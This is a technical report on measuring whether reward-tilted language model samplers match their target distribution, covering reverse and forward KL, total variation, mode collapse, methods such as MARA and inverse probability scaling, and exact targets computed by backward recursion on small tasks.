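# How to Measure Whether a Text Sampler Matches Its Reward-Tilted Target: Mode Coverage and Sample Quality

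## Reward-tilted samplers and what it means for one to be correct

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. A reward-tilted sampler is meant to draw texts from an altered version of that distribution, in which an exact formula makes some texts more likely and others less likely according to a numerical reward. Developers use such samplers to fit chat assistants to human preferences, to search for rare harmful outputs before a model's release, and to make generated text meet a condition such as mentioning a given word. A sampler is correct if it returns each text with the probability the formula gives it. Reading the outputs is a poor way to check this, because a sampler may return only convincing, high-reward texts and still leave out half of what it should produce.

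In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) set out to sample one-star reviews from GPT2-Medium, a small language model from 2019, using the prompt "I bought this". A classifier trained on Amazon reviews reads each finished text and outputs the probability that it is a one-star review. A correct sampler returns each text with a frequency proportional to GPT2-Medium's probability for the text multiplied by the classifier's probability for the one-star label. Suppose GPT2-Medium is twice as likely to write review A as review B, but the classifier gives A a score of 0.3 and B a score of 0.9. The relative weights are 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 for A and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for B, so a correct sampler returns B 1.5 times as often as A.

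### The target

The *base model*, $p_0$, is the language model before any reward comes in. It builds a text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and $p_0(y)$, its probability for the whole text $y$, is the product of the token probabilities, each given the tokens before it. The *reward* $r(y)$ is a number for the finished text, and $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the pull towards the base model. The *reward-tilted target* is

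$$\sigma(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

$Z$, the *partition function*, scales the scores so that they add up to one. Its sum runs over every possible text, so nobody can compute it directly for a real model. The ratio of two target probabilities does not involve $Z$ at all:

$$\frac{\sigma(y)}{\sigma(y')}=\frac{p_0(y)}{p_0(y')}\,e^{(r(y)-r(y'))/\beta}.$$

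Anyone who can run the base model and the reward can calculate how much more often one text should appear than another, without knowing how often either should appear.

The review case has this form if the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability and $\beta = 1$. A smaller $\beta$ tilts the base model more strongly. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) uses the log-probability from a sentiment classifier with $\beta = 0.1$, which raises the classifier's probability to the tenth power. If the base model finds two texts equally likely and the classifier scores them 0.9 and 0.5, the first is about 357 times as likely as the second under this target, compared with 1.8 times at $\beta = 1$. (Zhao and colleagues write $e^{\beta r}$, so a large $\beta$ in their paper corresponds to a small $\beta$ here.) Any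 non-negative *potential* $\phi(y)$ can replace the exponential. For example, a potential equal to one for texts that contain a certain word and zero for all others gives the base model restricted to texts with that word. Each prompt has its own target and its own $Z$, so a sampler can be correct for one prompt and wrong for another.

We can derive this target from Bayes' rule by taking the base model as a prior over reviews and the one-star label as an observation. The posterior probability of a review is its prior probability times the probability of the label given the review, divided by the overall probability of the label. That denominator is $Z$, which here is the chance that a review from the base model gets the one-star label. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) extends this interpretation to rewards in general, with $e^{r(y)/\beta}$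 as the evidence.

Reinforcement learning leads to the same place. The usual recipe for fine-tuning on human preferences trains a distribution $q$ to maximise

$$J(q)=\mathbb{E}_{q}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0),$$

the mean reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(y)-\log p(y)]$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. Writing out the divergence between $q$ and the target gives

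$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)}-\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right]+\log Z=\log Z-\frac{J(q)}{\beta}.$$

Hence $J(q)=\beta\,[\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\sigma)]$. Dymetman (2026) proves this identity the same way in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, and it also appears in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026). The objective reaches its maximum, $\beta\log Z$, only at $q=\sigma$. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty is therefore an attempt to build a sampler for $\sigma$, even when the people doing it think of it as reward maximisation.

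The two divergences in this derivation are easy to confuse. The penalty $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0)$ measures how far the sampler is from the base model, and it is non-zero for a correct sampler whenever the reward makes the target differ from the base model. The error $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\sigma)$ measures how far the sampler is from its target and should be zero. Changing the penalty changes the target. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that replacing the reverse-KL penalty with a forward-KL one defines a different family of optimal distributions. A test of a sampler therefore has to hold the target fixed. I think Korbak and colleagues are right to distinguish a target that fails to capture what people want from a sampler that fails to match its target.

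 A sampler that faithfully reproduces a target with a badly chosen reward is still correct in the second sense.

### The samplers, and whether anyone can score their outputs

We write $q(y)$ for the probability that a sampler returns the text $y$. Many checks depend on $q(y)$, which is easy to compute for some samplers and infeasible for others.

Fine-tuned *policies* are copies of the language model with retrained weights. A policy still generates token by token, so $q(y)$ is again a product of token probabilities, and one pass through the network computes it for any text, including texts the policy did not write. This computation has to use the same settings as sampling, because lowering the temperature or cutting off unlikely tokens changes $q$. A cut-off also gives some texts a probability of exactly zero.

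Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the best-known method for training policies. It draws texts from the current policy, scores them by reward minus the KL penalty, and adjusts the weights to make better-scoring texts more likely. By the identity above, this reduces $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\sigma)$. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) reduces the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\sigma\,\|\,q)$. This requires an average over the target, which DPG approximates by drawing texts from the policy and weighting each by $\sigma(y)/q(y)$. A common objective from work on generative flow networks (GFlowNets) trains the policy together with an estimate $\hat{Z}$ of $Z$, and penalises the squared difference between $\log(\hat{Z}q(y))$ and $\log(p_0(y)\phi(y))$. If that difference were zero for every text, $q$ would equal $\sigma$, but training covers only some texts. All three methods produce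 a policy whose $q(y)$ can be computed.

Inference-time methods don't change the model's weights and instead use extra computation on each draw. In *rejection sampling*, the base model writes a text and the sampler keeps it with probability $\phi(y)/M$, where $M$ is an upper bound on the potential. The texts it keeps are exact samples from $\sigma$, so $q(y)=\sigma(y)$, which can be computed up to the unknown $Z$. The acceptance rate is $Z/M$, which can be very low. When Zhao and colleagues sampled from a model that writes children's stories, looking for stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic, an exact sample could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. With other proposals, a usable bound may not exist. Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, therefore allow the constant to be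 smaller than a true bound. Their quasi-rejection sampler draws from a clipped version of the target, and they can still compute the probabilities of its outputs up to a normalising constant, which they estimate from samples.

*Importance sampling* draws $K$ candidates from a proposal, such as the base model or a fine-tuned policy. Each candidate gets an importance weight, its $p_0(y)\phi(y)$ divided by the proposal's probability for it, and the sampler returns one candidate with probability proportional to its weight. The effective sample size summarizes how uneven these weights are. We can compute the proposal's probability for a text, but not the sampler's probability of returning it, because that would require summing over every set of $K$ candidates that could have led to it.

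*Sequential Monte Carlo* (SMC) weights and selects texts while they are still being generated. It extends $K$ partial texts, or particles, one token at a time, copying promising ones and dropping others. A *twist function* estimates how promising each partial text is. Ideally it equals the average final potential over all the ways the base model might finish the text, and in practice a trained network approximates it. As with importance sampling, $q(y)$ for a returned text is intractable. Zhao and colleagues partly avoid this problem by scoring a simpler sampler that uses the twists to reweight each next token and never copies or drops partial texts. For that sampler, $q(y)$ is again a product of token probabilities.

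*Markov chain* methods such as Metropolis–Hastings start from some text, propose a change, often a local edit, and accept or reject it by a rule that favours higher target probability. The chain's distribution converges to $\sigma$ as the number of steps grows. Eikema and colleagues point out that this theorem doesn't give a concrete way to tell how many steps are enough, and a chain can seem to have explored the important texts when it has not. These chains cannot score their own outputs either.

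### Quality, coverage and three distances

A sampler has good *sample quality* if its outputs lie where the target puts probability, and good *coverage* if it reaches everything the target gives probability to, in the right proportions. Failures of quality and coverage call for different remedies. A *mode* is a group of similar texts that together hold noticeable target probability. *Mode collapse* means that the sampler gives far too little probability to one or more modes. In *over-dispersion*, the opposite problem, the sampler spreads its probability more widely than the target does.

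Three distances between $q$ and $\sigma$ recur in the literature:

$$\text{reverse KL:}\quad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\sigma)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\sigma(y)}$$

$$\text{forward KL:}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\sigma\,\|\,q)=\sum_y \sigma(y)\log\frac{\sigma(y)}{q(y)}$$

$$\text{total variation:}\quad \mathrm{TV}(q,\sigma)=\tfrac12\sum_y |q(y)-\sigma(y)|$$

Both KL divergences range from zero to infinity, and their unit is the *nat* when the logarithms are natural. Total variation ranges from zero to one and is the largest difference between the probabilities that $q$ and $\sigma$ assign to the same set of texts. All three are zero exactly when the sampler is correct.

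Reverse KL averages over the sampler's outputs. It is large when those outputs fall where the target has almost no probability, so it mostly measures quality, and texts the sampler never returns affect it only indirectly. Forward KL averages over the target and is large when the sampler gives too little probability to texts the target favours, so it is sensitive to coverage. It is harder to estimate because it requires exact samples from $\sigma$ or reweighted samples that approximate them.

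The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the common labels "mode seeking" for reverse KL and "mode covering" for forward KL. These labels describe what tends to happen when a model that cannot represent the target $\sigma$ is trained to minimise each divergence. If the model can represent $\sigma$, both divergences have the same optimum, as Go and colleagues note, although training may not reach it. The choice of divergence can reverse a ranking of samplers. On a toxic-story task, Zhao and colleagues measured reverse KL at 0.98 nats for PPO, 1.09 for DPG and 1.11 for the sampler built from their own learned twists. Forward KL reversed the order, with PPO at 1.32 nats, DPG at 1.12 and the twist-based sampler at 1.07.

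### Why mean reward measures neither

Papers and model developers often report the mean reward of a sampler's outputs, since it is easy to compute and needs neither $q(y)$ nor $Z$. But a correct sampler matches the target's mean reward, so exceeding it is as much an error as falling short. Korbak and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a policy that maximises only mean reward puts all its probability on the single best text, or on the few that tie for best, even if the reward perfectly captures what people want. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes collapse to the expected-return objective itself.

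A toy case from Dymetman puts numbers on this. There are five possible outputs, three valid ones with reward 1 and two invalid ones with reward 0, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. At $\beta=0.25$ the target has a mean reward of 0.982 and keeps the base model's proportions among the valid outputs. One of Dymetman's candidate samplers puts 88% of its probability on the third output alone. Its mean reward is 0.98, almost exactly right, yet its total variation distance from the target is 0.53. Another candidate keeps the proportions but returns an invalid output 7% of the time. Its mean reward of 0.93 looks worse, and its distance is only 0.05. (Dymetman himself measures against the limit of the target as $\beta$ goes to zero, the base model restricted to valid outputs, and gets 0.54 and 0.07.)

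Dymetman also trained a sampler, which addresses the objection that these samplers are contrived. It generated sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, with reward 1 when the first and last tokens matched. The policy could see only the previous token, so it could not represent the target. There were only 27 possible sequences, so he could maximise $J$ with exact gradient steps. As $\beta$ shrank, the mean reward rose to nearly 1, and at $\beta=0.1$ the policy put 97% of its probability on one of the nine valid sequences. Its total variation distance from the restricted base model settled near 0.67, although a policy of the same kind could have achieved about 0.37. At such small values of $\beta$, the restricted base model and the tilted target are almost the same distribution, so the distance from either is nearly the same.

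Go and colleagues saw a similar split with GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) on the sentiment target described above. Of four training objectives, reverse KL gave the highest mean classifier score and by far the lowest reverse KL, but it did not reduce forward KL, total variation or Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. The other three objectives reduced all four distances. On tasks that required a particular word, however, every objective reduced every distance the researchers could measure. High reward is therefore not enough to show that a sampler matches its target.

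### The two-mode example

The one-star reviews in the earlier example could be of two kinds, complaints that the product broke and complaints that it was the wrong size. The target gives each kind a probability of one half, and the classifier scores both kinds equally well. Suppose a sampler returns a wrong-size complaint with probability one in a million, but returns the reviews within each kind in the right proportions. Its probability then differs from the target's by the same factor for every review of a kind, so each sum over texts reduces to two terms.

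$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\sigma)=0.999999\,\ln\frac{0.999999}{0.5}+0.000001\,\ln\frac{0.000001}{0.5}\approx 0.69$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\sigma\,\|\,q)=0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.999999}+0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.000001}\approx 6.2$$

$$\mathrm{TV}(q,\sigma)=\tfrac12\,(0.499999+0.499999)\approx 0.5$$

The mean reward is exactly right, and a batch of 1,000 outputs has a 99.9% chance of containing no wrong-size complaints. The reverse KL barely changes as the omission gets worse, and cannot exceed $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ here. If the sampler produced wrong-size complaints with a probability of one in a billion, the forward KL would rise to about 9.7 nats and the reverse KL would still be 0.69. Missing smaller modes raises the reverse KL even less. A sampler that misses a tenth of the target's probability, and is otherwise correct, has a reverse KL of only 0.11.

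A sampler can also have good coverage but poor quality. Suppose it draws correctly from both kinds of complaint half the time and otherwise returns strings like "terrible terrible terrible", which the classifier scores as highly as real reviews but the base model almost never generates. Suppose also that the target assigns these strings a total probability of one in a million. The KL divergence that was small in the previous example is now large, and the one that was large is now small.

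| Measure | Sampler that drops a mode | Sampler that is half word salad |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0.69 | 6.2 |
| Forward KL (nats) | 6.2 | 0.69 |
| Total variation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean reward | correct | correct |

Even the 0.69 nats in the first column are hard to detect from the sampler's outputs. For every complaint about a broken product, $q(y)$ is almost exactly twice $\sigma(y)$, so a tester who can compute $q(y)$ and $p_0(y)\phi(y)$ but does not know $Z$ finds the same ratio between them on every output. A correct sampler would give that same ratio if $Z$ were half its true value.

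## How diverse the target itself is

A sampler can return nearly the same text every time and still be correct, because some reward-tilted targets put almost all their probability on a few texts. To tell whether repetitive output is a sampling error, we need to know how diverse the target is.

### The log-ratio of two texts

Taking the logarithm of the earlier formula for the ratio of two target probabilities splits it into two terms:

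$$\log\frac{\sigma(y_1)}{\sigma(y_2)}=\log\frac{p_0(y_1)}{p_0(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

The base model's preference enters at full strength whatever $\beta$ is. Only the reward difference depends on $\beta$.

Suppose a maths problem has two correct solutions, both with reward 1, and the base model writes one of them 1,000 times as often as the other. Because the rewards are equal, the target ratio is also 1,000 to 1 for any $\beta$. If nearly all of the target's probability were on these two solutions, a correct sampler would have about a 37% chance of omitting the rarer one from a batch of 1,000 samples.

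Suppose the base model finds two texts equally likely, but their rewards are 1.0 and 0.5. At $\beta=0.05$ the log-ratio is $0.5/0.05=10$, so the target makes the higher-reward text $e^{10}\approx 22{,}000$ times as likely. At $\beta=0.5$ the factor is only 2.7. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that a reward gap of 0.1 at $\beta=0.001$, which they describe as a commonly used value, gives a ratio of more than $10^{43}$. At that $\beta$, if a learned reward model scores two equally good answers 0.1 apart, the target gives the lower-scoring one almost no probability.

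When the base model favours one text and the reward favours the other, $\beta$ decides which comes out ahead. They are equally likely when

$$\beta=\frac{r(y_2)-r(y_1)}{\log p_0(y_1)-\log p_0(y_2)}.$$

If one text is 1,000 times as likely as another under the base model, but the rarer text's reward is 0.5 higher, the two are equally likely under the target at $\beta\approx0.072$. At $\beta=0.1$ the common text is still 6.7 times as likely, and at $\beta=0.05$ the rarer one is 22 times as likely. GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula for this switch on a toy distribution over 100 tokens with two high-reward regions. The formula predicted a switch at about 0.132, and in the policies they trained, the more likely region changed between 0.15 and 0.10.

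A mode contains many texts, so its probability is a sum. For two modes $A$ and $B$,

$$\frac{\sigma(A)}{\sigma(B)}=\frac{p_0(A)}{p_0(B)}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[e^{r/\beta}\mid A]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[e^{r/\beta}\mid B]}.$$

The average is over exponentiated rewards, so a few high-reward texts can affect a mode's probability more than its mean reward does. Let $A$ and $B$ be equally likely under the base model. Every text in $A$ has reward 0.8, while in $B$ one text in a hundred has reward 1.0 and the rest have 0.5. The target gives $A$ about 1.8 times the probability of $B$ at $\beta=0.05$, but at $\beta=0.02$ it gives $B$ about 220 times the probability of $A$, nearly all of it on the texts with reward 1.0.

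### Targets that are concentrated by construction

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the same work, concludes that the reward, the base model, and the type and strength of the regulariser together determine the target. It calls a target multimodal if all high-reward samples have high probability, which defines modes by reward alone. Many ordinary targets don't meet this definition, because a small $\beta$ with varied rewards puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring texts, and equal rewards preserve any imbalance in the base model.

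Their "mode collapse" therefore includes concentration in the target itself. In this report, a sampler that reproduces a concentrated target has not collapsed.

Swapping the regulariser does not remove the problem. With a forward-KL penalty, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,q)$, the optimum is

$$\frac{\beta\,p_0(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant above the maximum reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. Take a base model that answers correctly half the time, with reward 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and set $\beta=0.05$. The forward-KL optimum leaves 2.4% of its probability on wrong answers, compared with about two in a billion for the reward-tilted target. But two correct answers with a base ratio of 1,000 to 1 keep that ratio under both.

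GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold $\tau$ for a good text and picks as an anchor $z$ the good text that the base model finds most likely. Rewards below the threshold stay as they are. Every text at or above it gets

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\,[\log p_0(z)-\log p_0(y)].$$

Substituting this into the target gives $p_0(y)e^{\bar r(y)/\beta}=p_0(z)e^{r(z)/\beta}$, which is the same for every good text. In the 1,000-to-1 example at $\beta=0.05$, the rarer solution gets a bonus of $0.05\ln 1000\approx 0.35$, and the two become equally likely. Modes can still differ in probability, because some contain more good texts than others. A kind of answer with a million good wordings would get a thousand times the probability of a kind with a thousand.

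They first tested MARA by training the language model Qwen2.5-3B to output either "1" or "2" in a fixed format, with reward 1 for either answer. With the ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer, and most of those chose "1", which the base model preferred. With MARA, many runs produced the two answers about equally often, and the mean reward was still close to 1. I don't think a concentrated target can explain all of the ordinary runs. Because the rewards are equal, the target ratio of 1s to 2s is the base model's ratio at every $\beta$, so runs that settled on opposite answers cannot both have matched it.

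In a second test, they trained the chat model Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended prompts, using a learned reward model. The table below includes GRPO and RLOO, which are standard policy-gradient methods that compare several responses to the same prompt.

| Training | Reward from a separate model | Distinct word sequences | Embedding diversity | Functionally distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
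| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Embedding diversity did not improve. The standard errors in the last column are about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version has a noticeable lead there. On a drug-design task, MARA raised the number of distinct high-reward molecules from 6,569 to 6,834 at the lower of two reward thresholds, but the number of structurally separate groups fell from 67 to 59.

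### What maximising expected return does

Abhijeet Sinha, Sundari Elango and Dianbo Liu look at the training dynamics in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They reduce the problem to a softmax over a fixed list of outcomes and follow exact gradient ascent on the mean reward, with no sampling noise. Write $p_i$ for the current probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ for its reward minus the current mean reward. Then

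$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j.$$

Each outcome's update is multiplied by its probability. If two outcomes have the same above-average reward, the more probable one gets the larger update, and the gap between their probabilities grows.

Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse is inevitable even for equal rewards holds when wrong answers are also present. It is too strong if every outcome has the same reward, since each $a_i$ is then zero and the probabilities don't change. For example, if two correct answers start with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2 and one wrong answer starts with 0.4, then under these equations the ratio between the correct answers grows from 2 to about 8 at 99% accuracy and about 23 at 99.9%. A KL penalty changes the objective and therefore the end point. If the starting policy is the base model, the target keeps the ratio at 2 for any positive $\beta$,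 so a ratio of 8 would be a sampler error.

Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. The balance point is then $p_i=r_i/\sum_k r_k$, so outcomes appear in proportion to their rewards. This is a different target from the tilted one above. For rewards of 1.0 and 0.5, it gives a ratio of 2 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1.

In one experiment, an agent crosses a grid to reach one of two end points with equal rewards, and 35 paths lead to $A$ but only 7 to $B$. With GRPO, nearly every run ended at $A$, while with the scaled version, runs ended at $A$ and $B$ with similar frequency. A tilted target built on a uniform distribution over paths would give $A$ five times the probability of $B$, so neither result matches it. Which result is better depends on whether the designer wants balance over paths or over end points.

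On HypoSpace, a benchmark of reasoning problems with a finite list of valid answers, inverse probability scaling raised the share of valid answers recovered from 16% to 44% on causal inference, from 32% to 90% on 3D reconstruction, and from 9.5% to 61% on Boolean programs. FlowRL, which trains towards a reward-based distribution, did about as poorly as GRPO. Recovery measures whether an answer ever appears, so it is little help in judging the proportions in which answers appear.

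The drug-design comparison is harder to interpret. Sinha and colleagues report that, within 5,000 reward evaluations on one task, their method found 1,478 high-reward molecules and REINVENT, a standard method, found one. GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT on a task with the same name and threshold, and it found 100 such molecules in about 1,400 evaluations. The set-ups must have differed, and some of the apparent gain may come from a weak baseline.

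Using the method on free text also requires first deciding which texts count as the same outcome. The method estimates an outcome's probability by its frequency within a small group of samples. If every text in the group is different, each has the same frequency, so all rewards grow by the same factor and the correction has no effect.

### Accuracy and diversity among correct answers

Training often lowers a model's entropy, the average of $-\log q(y)$ over its outputs, and researchers often take this as a loss of diversity. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, separate two causes. When each answer is either correct or wrong and $\rho$ is the accuracy,

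$$H(q)=h(\rho)+\rho\,H(q^+)+(1-\rho)\,H(q^-).$$

Here $q^+$ is the sampler's distribution among correct answers, $q^-$ is its distribution among wrong ones, and $h(\rho)$ is the entropy of whether an answer is correct, which is at most 0.69 nats.

Suppose the correct answers have an entropy of 2 nats and the wrong ones 6 nats. Raising accuracy from 20% to 90% lowers the total entropy from 5.7 to 2.7 nats, although the correct answers are as varied as before. These numbers are invented, but when Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH, a set of competition problems, the entropy of wrong answers was usually several times that of correct ones.

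When the reward is either 1 or 0, every correct answer gets the same tilt, so the target's distribution among correct answers is the same as the base model's. We can therefore test a trained sampler by comparing the variety of its correct answers with that of correct answers sampled from the base model. If the sampler's are clearly less varied, it doesn't match the target. A drop in total entropy alone doesn't show this, because it could come from giving fewer wrong answers. Similar variety is weaker evidence of a match, because two distributions can have the same entropy and favour different answers.

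Huang and colleagues also explain how the real loss can arise. An ideal update leaves $q^+$ unchanged, but actual updates are noisy because they use a finite number of samples. Suppose two answers each have probability 0.5 and a noisy update moves the split to 60–40 in a random direction. On average each answer's probability is still 0.5, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats whichever answer gains. These losses accumulate when the model is trained repeatedly on its own outputs. The theorem requires entropy to curve downwards along the possible updates, so it does not cover every case. In their experiments, baselines that reduce update noise also slowed the fall in entropy.

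They then tried a penalty that applies only to changes in $q^+$, so the model could freely shift probability from wrong answers to correct ones. Over 20 passes through the training data, this conditional penalty preserved the correct-answer distribution about as well as an ordinary KL penalty and reached higher accuracy. The runs used a single random seed.

### Does a KL penalty prevent collapse?

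Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, argue that the tilted target cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution. If the base model gives every output a positive probability, so does the target, because the exponential weight is always positive.

Positive probability is a very weak guarantee. The sampler in the two-mode example gives wrong-size complaints a probability of one in a million, so it satisfies the guarantee while missing half of the target. Juneja and colleagues note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward actions as the penalty coefficient goes to zero. They also caution that gradient training may fail to find an equilibrium even when one exists.

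A stronger guarantee holds for texts with the maximum reward. If $y$ is one of them, then $Z\le e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so $\sigma(y)\ge p_0(y)$, which means the tilt never makes $y$ rarer than it was in the base model. This covers every correct answer when rewards are 1 and 0, but when the reward is graded, it doesn't cover an answer that scores just below the maximum.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues, more narrowly, that a model which collapses its reasoning incurs a KL penalty at least proportional to the length of the reasoning. The proof assumes that the collapse changes the model's behaviour at a constant fraction of positions, but a model can drop a mode by changing its behaviour at a single token. Suppose the base model picks between two equally likely approaches at one early token. A model that always picks the same approach, and otherwise follows the base model, has a KL divergence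 of $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ nats from it, however long the text is. At $\beta=0.001$ the penalty is 0.0007 units of reward.

Other papers blame the mode-seeking behavior of reverse KL, including *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) and Li, Li and colleagues' *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), which proposes an alternative called DMPO. This explanation is compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' account, since a target can be concentrated and training can still fail to match it.

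### Checking the target before the sampler

The log-ratio distinguishes these cases. Suppose a sampler returns one correct proof 50 times as often as another, and both have the same reward. If the base model's ratio is also 50 to 1, the sampler has this ratio right, and more balance would require a different target. If the base model's ratio is only 2 to 1, the sampler overweights the first proof by a factor of 25 relative to the second, an error of 3.2 nats. A sampler can also be more varied than its target, as results on small text tasks with known targets show.

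For a fine-tuned policy, the comparison needs only $\log q(y)$, $\log p_0(y)$ and the reward for each text. If a sampler cannot compute the probability of its outputs, the tester has to estimate it by counting samples, which works only if the outputs repeat or fall into groups. The predicted ratio must then be between whole modes. Either way, the tester needs at least one text from each mode. High-reward samples from the base model are a good source because they do not depend on what the sampler under test returns.

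## Small text tasks with exactly known targets

The log-ratio only compares texts with each other. On a small enough task, we can also compute $Z$, and therefore the probability of every text, so we can measure a sampler's distance from the target directly.

### Listing every text

The simplest method is to list all possible texts, multiply each one's base-model probability by its potential, and add up the products. The list has $V^L$ entries for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and texts of exactly $L$ tokens. For binary strings of length 20, that is about a million entries, which are easy to sum over if the base model and the reward are formulas that are quick to compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, roughly the size of GPT-2's, there are 2.5 billion texts of two tokens and 125 trillion of three.

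Most of this computation goes to the reward. One pass through a language model gives the probabilities of all $V$ next tokens, so the base model needs about $V^{L-1}$ passes, but a learned reward model has to score all $V^L$ texts. Limiting the replies to a fixed list, such as the integers from 0 to 100, makes enumeration practical even with a large language model.

### The backward recursion

Some targets have far too many texts to list but can still be computed exactly. The simplest case is a base model that is a Markov chain, in which each token depends only on the one before it. Let $\pi_a$ be the probability that the text starts with token $a$, and $P_{ab}$ the probability that $b$ follows $a$. Suppose the reward is a sum of terms $r_{ab}$, one for each pair of adjacent tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, work out the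 tilted target for this case. In the notation used here, they combine the two ingredients into one matrix,

$$G_{ab}=P_{ab}\,e^{r_{ab}/\beta}.$$

The unnormalised target score of a text is then $\pi_{y_1}G_{y_1y_2}G_{y_2y_3}\cdots G_{y_{L-1}y_L}$. To sum this over all texts, we start at the last token and work backwards:

$$h_L(a)=1,\qquad h_t(a)=\sum_b G_{ab}\,h_{t+1}(b).$$

$h_t(a)$ is the average exponentiated future reward over the base model's completions of a text whose $t$-th token is $a$. Apart from a factor for the reward already earned, it is the ideal twist function that sequential Monte Carlo learns to approximate.

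The same numbers give the partition function and the exact distribution of each token given the ones before it:

$$Z=\sum_a \pi_a h_1(a),\qquad \sigma(y_1=a)=\frac{\pi_a h_1(a)}{Z},\qquad \sigma(y_{t+1}=b\mid y_t=a)=\frac{G_{ab}\,h_{t+1}(b)}{h_t(a)}.$$

When we multiply these probabilities along a text, the $h$ terms cancel and leave the text's score divided by $Z$, so drawing one token at a time from them produces an exact target sample. The recursion takes about $LV^2$ multiplications, which is about 200 for binary strings of length 50. A full list of those strings would have $10^{15}$ entries.

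The last token can be replaced by any *state* that contains everything the remaining tokens and rewards depend on. If the reward depends on whether a certain word has appeared, the state is the last token plus a yes-or-no flag. If it depends on whether brackets balance, the state must include the number of open brackets. A reward given only at the end is included by setting $h_L(s)=\phi(s)$.

A probabilistic finite automaton is a base model that already has this form. In each of its finitely many states, it either stops or emits a symbol and moves to a next state, possibly the same one, with fixed probabilities. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026) uses the same backward sums for automata whose strings have no maximum length. The sums then cover infinitely many paths, and computing them takes time proportional to the cube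 of the number of states. Adding a reward can make such a sum diverge. If a state repeats with probability 0.6 and the reward doubles the weight each time, each repetition multiplies the weight by 1.2, so $Z$ is infinite and the target distribution does not exist.

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues also draw exact samples of strings in which a chosen event happens exactly $n$ times. This is a tilted target whose potential is one for strings that meet the condition and zero for all others. They add the number of occurrences so far to the state and choose each symbol according to the chance of reaching exactly $n$ from there.

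In a hidden Markov model, the text doesn't determine the state. We can still run the same recursion over the hidden states, sample a state path and a text together, and discard the path to get an exact sample of the text. To get the exact next-token distribution, we also need a forward pass that computes the probability of each hidden state given the text so far.

The method becomes impractical when each token depends on many previous tokens, because a dependence on the previous $k$ tokens gives up to $V^k$ states. A transformer conditions on the whole prefix, so every prefix is its own state and the recursion saves no computation over enumeration.

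### Sixteen strings worked in full

Take binary strings of length 4. The base model picks the first bit with a fair coin, and each later bit repeats the previous one with probability 2/3. The reward is the number of adjacent pairs "11", and $\beta=1/\ln 2\approx1.44$, so each such pair doubles a string's weight. With rows and columns in the order 0, 1,

$$G=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

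The recursion starts from $h_4=(1,1)$ and gives $h_3=(1,\,5/3)$, $h_2=(11/9,\,23/9)$ and $h_1=(5/3,\,103/27)$. Hence $Z=\tfrac12(5/3+103/27)=74/27\approx2.74$.

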